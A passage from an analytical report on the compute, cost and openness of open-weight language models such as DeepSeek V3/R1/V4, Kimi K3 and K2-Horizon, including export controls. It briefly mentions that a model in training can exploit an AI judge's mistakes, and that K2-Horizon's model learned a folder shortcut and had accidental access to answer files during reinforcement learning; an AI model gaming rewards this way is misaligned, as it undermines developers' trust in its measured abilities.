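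DeepSeek made the experts smaller and more numerous than in earlier mixture-of-experts models. Its model chooses 8 of 256 experts for each token, which allows about 410 trillion combinations, so the experts can specialise more narrowly. Choosing 2 of 64 experts, each four times as large, would take the same compute but allow only 2,016 combinations.

The router can also send too much work to a few experts, which overloads the chips that hold them and leaves others idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds a small positive or negative number to each expert's score when the router chooses between them. The training software adjusts these numbers after every step. They affect which experts the router picks but not how much the experts' outputs count.

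The second saving is in memory. To relate a token to earlier ones, a transformer stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for each token it has read. V3 has 128 attention heads, each of which relates tokens in a different way. Stored in full, their keys and values would take 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. With DeepSeek's *latent attention*, the model instead stores a compressed list of 576 numbers and reconstructs the keys and values from it when needed. The saving matters most when the model generates text, because memory limits how many answers a chip can work on at once. Reinforcement learning also benefits, because it requires the model to generate many long answers.

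DeepSeek also did most of V3's multiplications with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. Eight bits cover only a narrow range of values, and if engineers scale a whole table of numbers to fit its largest entry, the small entries lose precision. So DeepSeek used a separate scale for each group of 128 numbers or, for parameters, each 128-by-128 block.

A second problem was that the H800 rounds its running totals during 8-bit multiplication, which caused errors of nearly 2 per cent in one test. DeepSeek's software moves the totals to more precise storage after every 128 numbers. DeepSeek also kept the most sensitive parts of the model, including the router and attention, at higher precision. In the trials, the errors of the 8-bit models stayed within 0.25 per cent of those of the 16-bit models.

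The last saving reduced the time lost to the H800's slow links. V3's experts are spread over 64 chips in eight servers, so tokens constantly travel between chips. Moving them takes about as long as the calculations, so a chip that did one after the other would calculate only half the time. DeepSeek's software works on two batches of text at once, so a chip can calculate for one while data for the other is in transit. It also sends each token to at most four servers, because the links between servers are less than a third as fast as those inside them.

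At best, 8-bit arithmetic and this overlap would each double the speed, so without them the run might have cost up to four times as much. Both depended on skilled engineers, who wrote their own training software from scratch. Even so, the chips reached only about 17 per cent of their peak 8-bit speed.

### R1 and answers a program can check

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., Nature, 2025) describes R1's training. DeepSeek first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, from V3's base model without showing it any worked solutions. The model attempted mathematics, programming and logic problems, and a program checked the final answer or ran the code. DeepSeek avoided using another AI model to judge the reasoning, because a model in training can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

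For each question the model wrote 16 answers, and the training software compared them with each other:

**advantage of an answer = (its reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards**

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then adjusts the parameters to make the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question. An older method uses a second large model to estimate the expected reward. Comparing answers within a group avoids that extra computation.

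R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers grew longer, and it increasingly checked and corrected its own work. But it mixed English with Chinese and followed ordinary instructions poorly.

To make R1, DeepSeek trained the base model on several thousand readable examples and repeated the reinforcement learning. It then collected about 800,000 examples, most of them correct answers from that model, and fine-tuned the base model on them. In a final round of reinforcement learning, it used other models to score the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on AIME, hardly more than R1-Zero, but it scored 87.6 on a test of following general instructions, compared with 24.7 for R1-Zero.

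The supplement, also included in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives the cost. Training ran on 512 H800s and took about 198 hours for R1-Zero and 80 hours for R1. Preparing examples took another 5,000 GPU-hours, bringing the total to 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at $2 each. This excludes preliminary experiments with a smaller model and, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* notes, the roughly $6 million for V3.

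The $294,000 reported for R1 covers only the last stage of training, for a developer that already has a model like V3. Some coverage overlooked this, including ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water*, which compared the figure with a forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a new model could one day cost $100 billion.

### Who reproduced R1?

For a small team, R1's answers were more useful than the method that produced them. When DeepSeek applied that method, reinforcement learning, to a 32-billion-parameter open-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family, the model scored 47 per cent on AIME. A Qwen model of the same size scored 72.6 per cent after fine-tuning on R1's 800,000 examples. Those examples contain about 4.3 billion tokens, so three passes through them would take some 2,000 GPU-hours and cost about $4,000.

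Three outside projects from early 2025 show what others could do with the published method. TinyZero and DeepScaleR came from groups at the University of California, Berkeley, and DAPO came from Tsinghua University and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

| Project | Parameters | Budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyZero | 3 billion | under $30 | learned to search for and check solutions to a number puzzle |
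| DeepScaleR | 1.5 billion | about $4,500 | AIME score rose from 29 to 43 per cent |
| DAPO | 32 billion | half the training steps of DeepSeek's own 32-billion run | 50 per cent on AIME |

DAPO is the most informative because its team started with the same kind of model as DeepSeek. The team's first attempt with the published method scored 30 per cent, and they suspected that DeepSeek had left out important details. They then developed their own improvements, beat DeepSeek's score of 47 per cent, and released their code and data.

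None of the three reproduced all of R1. They worked on mathematics or puzzles, with models a small fraction of V3's size, and skipped the stages that turned R1-Zero into a general assistant. DeepScaleR also started from a model that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's answers. They confirmed that rewarding checkable answers works on a small budget if someone else has paid for the pre-training.

### What Moonshot and K2-Horizon took from DeepSeek

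Developers that pre-trained their own models could use V3's design. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, and its report, *Kimi K2* (2025), compares the two models:

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 61 | 61 |
| Experts chosen per token | 8 | 8 |
| Experts that process every token | 1 | 1 |
| Experts to choose from | 256 | 384 |
| Attention heads | 128 | 64 |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 32.6 billion |

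Moonshot also adopted latent attention, and ran its own experiments on the features it considered changing. In small models, using 384 experts instead of 256 achieved the same error with about 13 per cent less compute. Doubling the number of attention heads reduced errors by only 0.5 to 1.2 per cent, but increased the compute needed to generate each new token by 83 per cent for a text of 128,000 tokens. Moonshot therefore used more experts and fewer heads.

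This is the clearest evidence so far that publishing a paper saves other developers experiments. Moonshot could treat V3 as a successful full-size test and look for improvements on it. Nobody has measured the saving, but Kimi K2's pre-training took about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would cost $4.9 million on the assumptions used for the $29 million model, so avoiding one failed run of that size would have saved the same amount.

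Moonshot used Muon, a newer method of adjusting parameters that lets a model learn more from the same text but can make attention scores grow out of control. One common remedy does not work with latent attention, which Moonshot had borrowed from DeepSeek, so Moonshot had to invent another. DeepSeek later adopted Muon for V4, following many of the settings Moonshot had published.

The K2-Horizon team, at a university in Abu Dhabi, borrowed more selectively for its family of fully open models. *K2-Horizon* (2026) credits DeepSeek for the design of the experts in its two mixture-of-experts models. For attention, the team kept an older, simpler method in which several heads share the same keys and values. Its largest model stores 2,048 numbers per token in each layer, compared with V3's 576.

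### Had the compute barrier fallen?

Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent between 24 and 27 January 2025, a few days after R1's release. Taboga attributes part of the drop to investors concluding that AI would need fewer chips than they had thought, though he warns that company results were also moving prices over the same days.

Others saw nothing unusual in DeepSeek's costs. Amodei argued that month that V3 was an expected point on a curve of falling costs, and SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation. Amodei runs a competitor, but estimates of training compute are consistent with his claim. Epoch AI puts GPT-4's training compute at about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a model as good as GPT-4 should have needed 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP when V3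 appeared 21 months later, close to the 3.3 × 10²⁴ that V3 used.

V3 was better than the original GPT-4, so it was somewhat ahead of the curve. It was far ahead when compared with Llama 3.1. V3 came out five months later and used an eleventh of the compute, while the curve predicts about two-thirds. But Meta had chosen a dense design, which takes more compute to train, so the comparison favors V3.

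The size of DeepSeek's chip stock is less certain. If SemiAnalysis's estimate was right, all the chips together could have completed the final training runs of V3 and R1 in under three days. That would have left plenty of compute for experiments, and DeepSeek would have been short of chips only compared with the largest American companies.

### V4 as a test

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026 in two sizes. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the parameters and tokens, from which the training compute follows:

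| | V3 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 284 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 13 billion | 49 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 32 trillion | 33 trillion |
| Pre-training compute (FLOP) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Cost at $2 an hour and 35 per cent utilisation | $5.3 million | $4.0 million | $15.6 million |

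The last row is only for comparison, because V4 may have been trained on different chips. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek used Huawei chips. The V4 paper describes testing part of the software on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, but that does not settle which ones DeepSeek used for training.

V4-Flash took a quarter less compute to train than V3, yet its base model beats the base model of V3.2, an updated version of V3, on most of DeepSeek's tests. It does worse on some, including a programming test. V4-Pro took three times as much compute as V3. The table also leaves out post-training, in which DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and programming, then trained a single model to imitate them.

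V3's training had gone smoothly, but at V4's larger scale the model's errors repeatedly shot up, and going back to an earlier saved copy did not stop this from happening again. DeepSeek remedied the problem by choosing the experts with a slightly older copy of the router and by capping extreme values inside the experts. Its researchers do not fully understand why these methods work but published them anyway, which may help other developers avoid failed runs.

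V4 is evidence against the idea that cheap training would reduce demand for chips. Taboga finds that demand did not decline in the eighteen months after R1, and DeepSeek used its more efficient methods to train a larger model as well as a cheaper one. But how little compute DeepSeek still needs is harder to explain if V3 was only ordinary progress. V4-Pro's pre-training took about a fiftieth of the compute xAI had used for Grok 4 nine months earlier. Yet DeepSeek reports that the model scores above OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on standard reasoning tests and only slightly below GPT-5.4, a gap DeepSeek estimates at three to six months.

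## Kimi K3: a near-frontier open-weight model under chip controls

Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that based Kimi K2 on DeepSeek's design, launched a much larger successor, Kimi K3, on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. Its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, more than twice as many active parameters as DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Moonshot has roughly 300 employees, according to The Decoder.

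| | Kimi K2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | July 2025 | July 2026 |
| Total parameters | 1 trillion | 2.8 trillion |
| Active parameters | 32.6 billion | 104 billion |
| Layers | 61 | 93 |
| Experts chosen per token | 8 of 384 | 16 of 896 |
| Longest text in training | 128,000 tokens | about 1 million tokens |

### Just behind the leaders

Moonshot AI conceded in its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), that K3 trailed the two strongest closed models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The table gives Artificial Analysis' July scores, as reported in codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, and Moonshot's own comparison from its Hugging Face page.

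| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis' index | 57.1 | 59.9 | 58.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (tasks on a computer's command line) | 88.3 | 88.0 | 88.8 |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 91.2 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| HLE (expert-level questions, without tools) | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 |
| CritPt (research-level physics) | 23.4 | 28.6 | 32.3 |

The next open-weight model on the index, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, scored 51.1. K3 was therefore much closer to the best closed models than to other open-weight models, though clearly weaker on research-level questions.

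Some of K3's leads over Fable 5 are less impressive than they look. When Fable 5 refuses a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. K3 beat Fable 5 by 42 to 35 on a set of long programming tasks, but Opus 4.8 had replaced Fable 5 in 35 per cent of its attempts. K3 also came first in a blind test in which developers compared web pages built by different models. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* gives its rating as 1,678, against 1,634 for Fable 5, and on the usual rating formula a 44-point lead means K3 would win only about 56 per cent of direct comparisons.

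### Where the 2.5-fold gain comes from

Moonshot says that K2's methods need about 2.5 times as many operations as K3's to reach the same validation loss, which is the average error in predicting text that the model has not trained on. It credits the improvement jointly to changes in the model's design, training text and training settings.

One change is to attention. An ordinary attention layer compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so a text twice as long takes about four times as much of this work. Three-quarters of K3's layers use Kimi Delta Attention instead. There, each attention head keeps a single table of 128 by 128 numbers, however long the text is. For each token, the layer computes a key, which works like an address, and a value to store at that address:

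**new table = faded table + β × key × (value − what the faded table returns for that key)**

The layer first fades each row of the table at a rate that depends on the current token, which makes room for new information. It then writes to the table with a strength set by β, a number between 0 and 1. For example, if a text sets a variable to 3 and later to 5, nothing fades, and β is 1, the layer adds only the difference, 2, so the table returns 5. A simpler layer that added every new value would return 8.

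A fixed-size table cannot hold every detail of a million tokens, so K3 keeps full attention in 24 of its 93 layers, using the compressed storage that DeepSeek invented. By codepointer's figures, storing a million tokens this way takes about 28 gigabytes, compared with 107 if all 93 layers used DeepSeek's method.

K3 also passes information between layers differently from an ordinary transformer, in which each layer adds its output to a running total and later layers receive only that total. K3 groups its layers into blocks of up to 12 and keeps a separate total for each block, so a late layer can draw mainly on the most useful blocks.

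The third design change is to the experts. K3 halves the length of the list of numbers it sends to each chosen expert, which reduces traffic between chips and makes 896 experts practical. With so many experts, DeepSeek's method of sharing out the work becomes hard to tune, because it raises or lowers each expert's score by a fixed step, which either overshoots or takes too long. Moonshot's software instead calculates the right adjustment from one batch of text. If each expert should receive 1,000 tokens from a batch of 56,000, the software looks for the adjustment that would send 1,000 tokens to that expert.

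Moonshot tested the new attention method in Kimi Linear, a model with 3 billion active parameters that it released nine months before K3. It also retuned the learning rate, the batch size and the ratio of text to parameters. When it compared two schedules for lowering the learning rate, it searched for the best settings for each separately, because shared settings would have favoured whichever schedule they suited better. Other developers can now skip that search, or at least start from its result.

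A gain of 2.5 times in a year is not unusual, since Ho and colleagues' estimate implies about 2.8 times. Moonshot's figure counts operations, not the time they take, so it leaves out gains from faster software. According to Moonshot, late in development an early version of K3 did most of the team's work on speeding up GPU programs, which saved some scarce engineering time.

### How much compute K3 took

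Nvidia's page on K3 lists the amount of training text as undisclosed, so K3's training compute can only be estimated as a range. The low estimate assumes that Moonshot used 15.5 trillion tokens, as it did for K2. The middle estimate adds the roughly 15 trillion further tokens that Moonshot used to train K2's successor, described in *Kimi K2.5* (2026). The high estimate assumes 45 trillion tokens, as for Thinking Machines' Inkling. The cost estimates assume 35 per cent utilisation and $2 an hour, as for the hypothetical $29 million model.

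| Assumed tokens | Pre-training compute (FLOP) | GPU-hours | Cost | Time on 20,000 H100s or H200s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15.5 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 8 million | $16 million | 16 days |
| 30.5 trillion | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 15 million | $31 million | 32 days |
| 45 trillion | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 23 million | $45 million | 47 days |

The middle estimate is almost the same as the hypothetical model's compute. It is about a twenty-sixth of the compute xAI used for Grok 4 a year earlier, although xAI's figure includes reinforcement learning and these estimates do not. A run of this size would not have produced a near-frontier model without better methods, extensive post-training and, if the White House is right, distillation from Claude.

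Moonshot relied on more compute as well as better methods, although its president, Yutong Zhang, said in early 2026 that the company "didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute" (Fortune, 2026). On the middle estimate, K3's pre-training used about six times as much compute as K2's. Combined with the 2.5-fold gain in efficiency, this is equivalent to training with K2's methods on about 16 times K2's compute, with the extra compute contributing more than the efficiency gain. Even on the low estimate, K3's pre-training used 3.2 times as much compute as K2's.

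Moonshot has not given an official cost for either model. In November 2025, news reports put the cost of K2 Thinking, a reasoning version of K2, at $4.6 million. Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, replied that this "is not an official number" and that the cost was hard to quantify because much of it went on research and experiments (Lv, 2025, *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*). The figure is plausible for a final run, since K2's pre-training would cost $4.9 million on the assumptions used here. If K3's pre-training took the same share of R&D compute as final runs did at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, the research behind K3 cost between $135 million and $320 million in compute alone.

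### Chips from Alibaba and Thailand

Moonshot trained K2 on H800s, the chips that DeepSeek had used for V3. The origin of K3's chips is less certain. Bloomberg reported that Moonshot trained K3 on a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia chips from Alibaba, a cloud provider and one of Moonshot's largest investors. According to The Next Web's summary of the report, several unnamed sources identified the chips as H200s, which have the same peak speed as H100s but more memory. Alibaba denied supplying H200s and declined to say which chips were involved, but it did not deny the 20,000-chip arrangement.

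Training time depends heavily on the type of chip. A cluster of 20,000 H800s would be about as fast as one of 20,000 H200s. The H20, a slower chip that Nvidia later made for China, has about 15 per cent of the H100's peak speed, so 20,000 of them would take seven months instead of 32 days on the middle estimate. Moonshot's notes on its tests show that it had access to some H20s and H200s, but not which chips trained the model.

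The US government alleges that Moonshot also used Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200. Michael Kratsios, a White House official, accused the company of acquiring them illegally, and The Next Web says Moonshot got access through Thailand. *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, in Tom's Hardware, says the allegation covers both buying the chips and renting time on them from foreign clouds. An unnamed person familiar with Moonshot confirmed that it could get Blackwells through Southeast Asia but did not say whether it bought or rented them. Buying them would have broken US rules, while renting was generally legal at the time.

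If the report about the H200s is right, those chips could have finished pre-training in two to seven weeks, so Moonshot would not have needed Blackwells for it. It could still have used Blackwells for experiments, reinforcement learning or serving customers. Moonshot was certainly short of serving capacity after the launch. Genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* says demand was so high that the company had to pause new subscriptions.

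### A barrier made by law

US export controls have restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. They are a barrier to entry even by Stigler's narrow definition, because a Chinese newcomer bears a cost that established American developers do not. Buyers can't get around the controls by paying more, because the seller needs the US government's permission at any price. China adds another barrier by blocking imports of Blackwell chips to encourage its domestic chip industry.

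At first, the controls restricted where chips could be shipped more than who could use them. A company in Beijing could not import a Blackwell chip, but it could rent one in a data centre in another country and send its programs and data there. Training works well remotely because the chips exchange most of their data with each other, and the developer needs only the finished parameters.

The United States moved to close this route with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) explains that advanced chips now need a licence if they are for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The licence requirement therefore depends on who a data centre's customers are as well as where it is.

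Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This implies a current interval of about six months, which fits the time between K2.5 and K3. If the interval doubled, Moonshot's newest model would be six months old on average instead of three, and so further behind the frontier.

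A complete loss of access is the worst case, because the government can still grant licences. The effect also depends on where Alibaba's 20,000 chips are, which is not publicly known. The rule would not directly affect a cluster in China but could affect one that Alibaba rents abroad.

K3 shows that the chip controls failed to keep a Chinese developer far from the frontier, and The Next Web concludes from it that they have not worked as intended. The controls may still have slowed Moonshot. Days before the launch, SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese laboratories were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier", and K3 fell slightly short of the two leading models. Nobody can tell how good K3 would have been if Moonshot had been free to buy all the chips it could afford.

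The controls may also have encouraged Moonshot to publish. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argues in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that open weights let a company spread its influence even when it lacks the hardware to serve every user itself. Other companies run the model on their own chips, while Moonshot keeps selling subscriptions and access.

### Running K3

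Anyone can download K3, but few can run it at a reasonable speed. The files take up 1.56 terabytes, even though Moonshot stores most of the parameters as 4-bit numbers. Holding them in memory takes at least 20 H100s or 12 H200s, not counting the memory needed for users' text. Dell's copy of Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page lists one compatible server, which uses Nvidia's newer B300 chips. Moonshot recommends a system of 64 or more chips with fast links between them. At $2 an hour each, 64 chips would cost about $1.1 million a year.

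The larger system makes each answer cheaper. A chip has to read an expert's parameters from memory whether the expert then processes one token or a hundred. If 1,000 users are each waiting for their next token, an expert in K3 processes about 18 tokens per read, on average. With 10 users, most experts are idle, and the rest rarely process more than one token at a time. Serving many users requires more memory for their texts, and spreading the experts over 64 chips, 14 on each, frees that memory.

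A small company can avoid all this by paying a hosting service. On the day Moonshot released the weights, seven providers were already offering K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*).

K2's licence asked very large commercial users only to display the model's name. K3's licence is stricter for businesses that sell access to models. If such a business and its affiliates have more than $20 million in total revenue over any 12 months, it must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Revenue unrelated to K3 counts, so a large cloud company needs an agreement even if it earns almost nothing from the model. The clause does not apply to a manufacturer that runs K3 only for its own staff. Moonshot calls K3 "open-weight" and avoids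 the term "open source".

### Building on K3

The release also saves other developers work on their own models. *Kimi K3* (Diogenes / Oratis) counts six software projects that Moonshot released under permissive licences, including programs for the new attention method, for spreading the model's experts over many chips, and for running the isolated virtual computers in which K3 performed tasks. Moonshot created more than 51 million of these during training and testing.

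Outside researchers have begun to use the published design. *GC-MoE K3* (2026), for example, studies how to run K3's expert layers on 8, 16 or 32 chips when the model generates text. Earlier Kimi models also helped other companies. Fortune reports that Thinking Machines used K2.5 to generate early post-training data for Inkling, and that the programming company Cursor used Kimi to help build its coding agent.

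Adapting K3 itself is harder than the cost of the computation suggests. Training it on another 10 billion tokens would take about 5,000 GPU-hours, or $10,000. But a common way of training all of a model's parameters needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, to store the parameter, its correction and a record of earlier corrections. For K3 that is 45 terabytes, the combined memory of 560 H100s. A team could rent that many for a day, but it would need to find them in one place and know how to use them.

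Repeating the original training run would be harder still. Moonshot described how it collected its training text but did not release the text. Moonshot's fast code for the new attention method covers only the forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions. A developer has to write fast code for the backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters, or use slower public code.

Tim Rots, an outside developer, rebuilt Kimi K3's design from the technical report alone and published the code on GitHub. His version has 104.1 billion active parameters, compared with 104.2 billion in Moonshot's report. He had to choose nine settings himself because the report's main table does not specify them. He then trained a model of about 20 million parameters, small enough for an ordinary computer. He lists training the full model and reproducing its scores as out of reach because Moonshot's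 data and internal tests are not available.

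## K2-Horizon: publishing the data, code and logs as well as the weights

The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi published far more about K2-Horizon than Moonshot did about Kimi K3. K2-Horizon is a family of six models built by the university's Institute of Foundation Models, which was founded in May 2025. The models are unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2, despite the similar name. MBZUAI (2026) announced them on 3 September 2026, and a long technical report followed later in the autumn.

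### What the release contains

The technical report, *K2-Horizon*, lists the following:

| Released | Amount |
|---|---|
| Models | 6, with 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters |
| Checkpoints (copies of the models saved during training) | 380 |
| Training text | 21.6 terabytes |
| Training logs | 58 runs |
| Code | 17 repositories |

The largest K2-Horizon model is a mixture-of-experts with 23.6 billion active parameters. Few other developers publish their data, code and logs as well as their weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

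MBZUAI said in September that every K2-Horizon model came with its code and training data. But the download page for the largest model, IFM's *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, had only the finished weights and listed the rest as coming later. The data and code for the 7-billion-parameter model were already public, according to *K2 Horizon 7B GGUF*.

The release does not include all of the training text. The team does not redistribute the other people's datasets that it used, which contain about 9 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and instructions and nearly 2 trillion tokens in languages other than English. Other developers can download many of these datasets from their original publishers. For the later stages of training, the team released the programs that produced the text instead of the text itself.

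About 10 trillion of the pre-training tokens are synthetic. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B generated 800 billion tokens of worked solutions to mathematics problems. Generating them took roughly 70,000 to 290,000 GPU-hours, assuming two operations per parameter for each token and 5 to 20 per cent utilisation. At $2 an hour, that is $140,000 to $580,000 that anyone who downloads the solutions does not have to spend.

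Outsiders can also search the published training text for test questions. They could not do this for Llama 4 when critics accused Meta of training it on test questions. The K2-Horizon team ran its own search and removed more than 88,000 documents. Its method misses paraphrased or translated questions, but other researchers can now try a better one.

### Strong with tools, weak in science

The team compared its largest model with four open-weight models from about the same time. Nemotron 3 Ultra comes from Nvidia.

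| | K2-Horizon | GLM-5.2 | MiniMax M3 | Inkling | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 23 billion | 40 billion | 23 billion | 41 billion | 55 billion |
| Toolathlon-Verified (tasks that require several software tools) | 65.3 | 59.9 | 53.7 | 45.5 | 34.3 |
| SWE-Atlas-QnA (questions about large programs) | 48.4 | 46.4 | 42.3 | 25.5 | not tested |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 70.2 | 77.9 | 65.2 | 55.1 | 53.9 |
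| HLE, without tools | 32.0 | 41.1 | 39.0 | 31.9 | 28.4 |
| CritPt | 8.6 | 20.9 | 3.7 | 5.4 | 3.1 |

K2-Horizon did well on tasks that use software tools, given how few parameters it uses per token. Its main weakness, as the team acknowledges, is expert-level science. It scored 9 points below GLM-5.2 on HLE's expert questions and got less than half of GLM-5.2's score on CritPt's research-level physics problems.

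The comparison leaves out stronger open-weight models. Kimi K3 scored 88.3 on Terminal-Bench, 43.5 on HLE and 23.4 on CritPt. The much smaller Qwen3.8-27B beat K2-Horizon's largest model on two of these tests, scoring 79.8 on Terminal-Bench and 33.9 on HLE, according to *K2 Horizon 32B GGUF*.

The largest K2-Horizon model scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index, 30 points more than its predecessor (24/7 Wall St., *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free*, 2026). In July, GLM-5.2 scored 51 and Kimi K3 scored 57, but the comparison is approximate because Artificial Analysis revised the index in early September.

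K2-Horizon is fully open, but much of its final score came from a late stage of training that relied on other developers' models, whose own training data are secret. After reinforcement learning, the largest K2-Horizon model scored 46.1 on Terminal-Bench and 20.0 on HLE. The team then fine-tuned it on 330 billion tokens of examples, generated mainly by Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the scores rose to 70.2 and 32.0.

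### Loss spikes and discarded branches

A model's *loss*, its average error in predicting text, normally falls slowly during pre-training but sometimes rises suddenly. Such a *loss spike* may pass within a few steps or do lasting damage. Meta had loss spikes while training OPT-175B, as did DeepSeek with V4, but K2-Horizon's logs record how often spikes occurred in its training and what the staff did each time.

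The team measures how unusual a loss is by comparing it with the recent past:

**spike score = (current loss − recent median loss) ÷ typical recent deviation from that median**

A spike begins when the score rises above 5 and ends once the score has stayed below 2 for three steps. For example, if the median is 0.90 and the typical deviation is 0.01, a loss of 0.96 has a score of 6 and counts as a spike.

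The software saves a checkpoint about every 250 steps, so the team can go back to the latest one (a restart) or to an earlier one (a rollback). The abandoned steps form a branch that contributes nothing to the finished model. The team trained the 375-billion-parameter model in two phases because it started the run before all the training text was ready.

| Run | Spikes in the finished model's history | Spikes on discarded branches | Rollbacks |
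|---|---|---|---|
| 375 billion, phase 1 | 83 | 184 (69%) | 29 |
| 375 billion, phase 2 | 71 | 38 (35%) | 11 |
| 32 billion | 100 | 5 (5%) | 13 |
| 7 billion | 403 | 106 (21%) | 43 |

The loss curve of the finished model omits more than two-thirds of the spikes in phase 1. The largest model's deepest rollback discarded 4,217 steps, or about 140 billion tokens, which would have cost about $32,000 at 35 per cent utilisation and $2 an hour.

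An automatic monitor handles the routine cases. Every 30 minutes, it checks the past 35 minutes of training. If the loss stayed above 0.97 for ten steps in a row and exceeded 1.2 at least once, the monitor restarts training from the last checkpoint before the trouble. The thresholds suit only this run, so another team would have to choose its own.

Sometimes the monitor can't solve the problem. Near step 199,555 of phase 1, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run resumed from step 199,500, but the loss spiked again at nearly the same place on five of the six attempts that got that far. Going back to step 196,000 got the run past that point. The problem returned about a thousand steps later, and the run resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times before a rollback to step 200,000 worked. The team set no limit on these repeats because they alert an engineer, who decides how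 far to go back.

The logs also help other developers decide what to watch. The team tested whether unusually large corrections to the parameters warn of a spike, and found that they do so only in the last ten steps, when the spike may already have begun. Spikes also continued late into most of the runs, whereas nearly all of those in the team's previous model, *K2-V2* (2025), came early. The team suspects the learning rate is responsible, because it fell throughout K2-V2's training but stayed at its peak in most of the K2-Horizon runs.

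The K2-Horizon team also reports several of its mistakes. It used the same folder name for the code in every practice programming task, so the model learned to look in that folder. When a task put the code elsewhere without naming the folder, the model's success rate fell by 40 per cent. During reinforcement learning, the team accidentally gave the model access to private team files that contained the answers to some tasks.

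### How small experiments set the recipe

The team considered three mixtures of training text: one with more web pages, one with more mathematics, and one with more examples of instructions and answers. For each mixture, it trained 33 small models, with 36 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and used them to predict a large model's loss on different kinds of text. It then predicted test scores from those losses, using results from earlier experiments.

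| Average over 13 tests | More web pages | More instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Measured, 1.5 billion parameters | 36.6 | 40.5 |
| Predicted, 31 billion parameters | 57.4 | 55.1 |

The mixture with more instructions performed best in the small models but was predicted to perform worst of the three in large ones. Instructions help a small model quickly, but the benefit soon levels off, while a larger model can learn more from varied web pages. The team chose the mixture with more web pages.

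Nobody knows whether that was right, because the team did not train a large model on the other mixtures. The prediction also extrapolates a long way, to models 20 times as large as any in the experiment, trained on about 340 times as many tokens. But the experiment was cheap. On the same assumptions as before, the largest of the small models would have cost less than $900 to train, so all 99 together would have cost less than $90,000.

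For the learning rate, small experiments suggested a simple rule:

**peak learning rate ≈ k ÷ √(active parameters in billions)**

All six models fit this rule with k between 0.00068 and 0.00086. The largest model used 0.00014. For the hypothetical $29 million model, with 100 billion active parameters, the rule gives 0.00007 to 0.00009, although no model in the family has more than a third as many active parameters.

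The team also used other developers' published settings as starting points. It copied the dimensions of three dense models from Qwen and first planned to process about as much text per training step as DeepSeek-V3 had. Small tests gave better results with half that amount, so the team halved it for the largest model. Results in those tests improved by 3 to 5 per cent on the training text but by about 1 per cent or less on new text, so this finding is weaker guidance than the learning-rate rule.

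### An estimate of the compute

The team trained the models on Nvidia H200s. These estimates use the standard formula for pre-training, with 35 per cent utilisation and $2 an hour:
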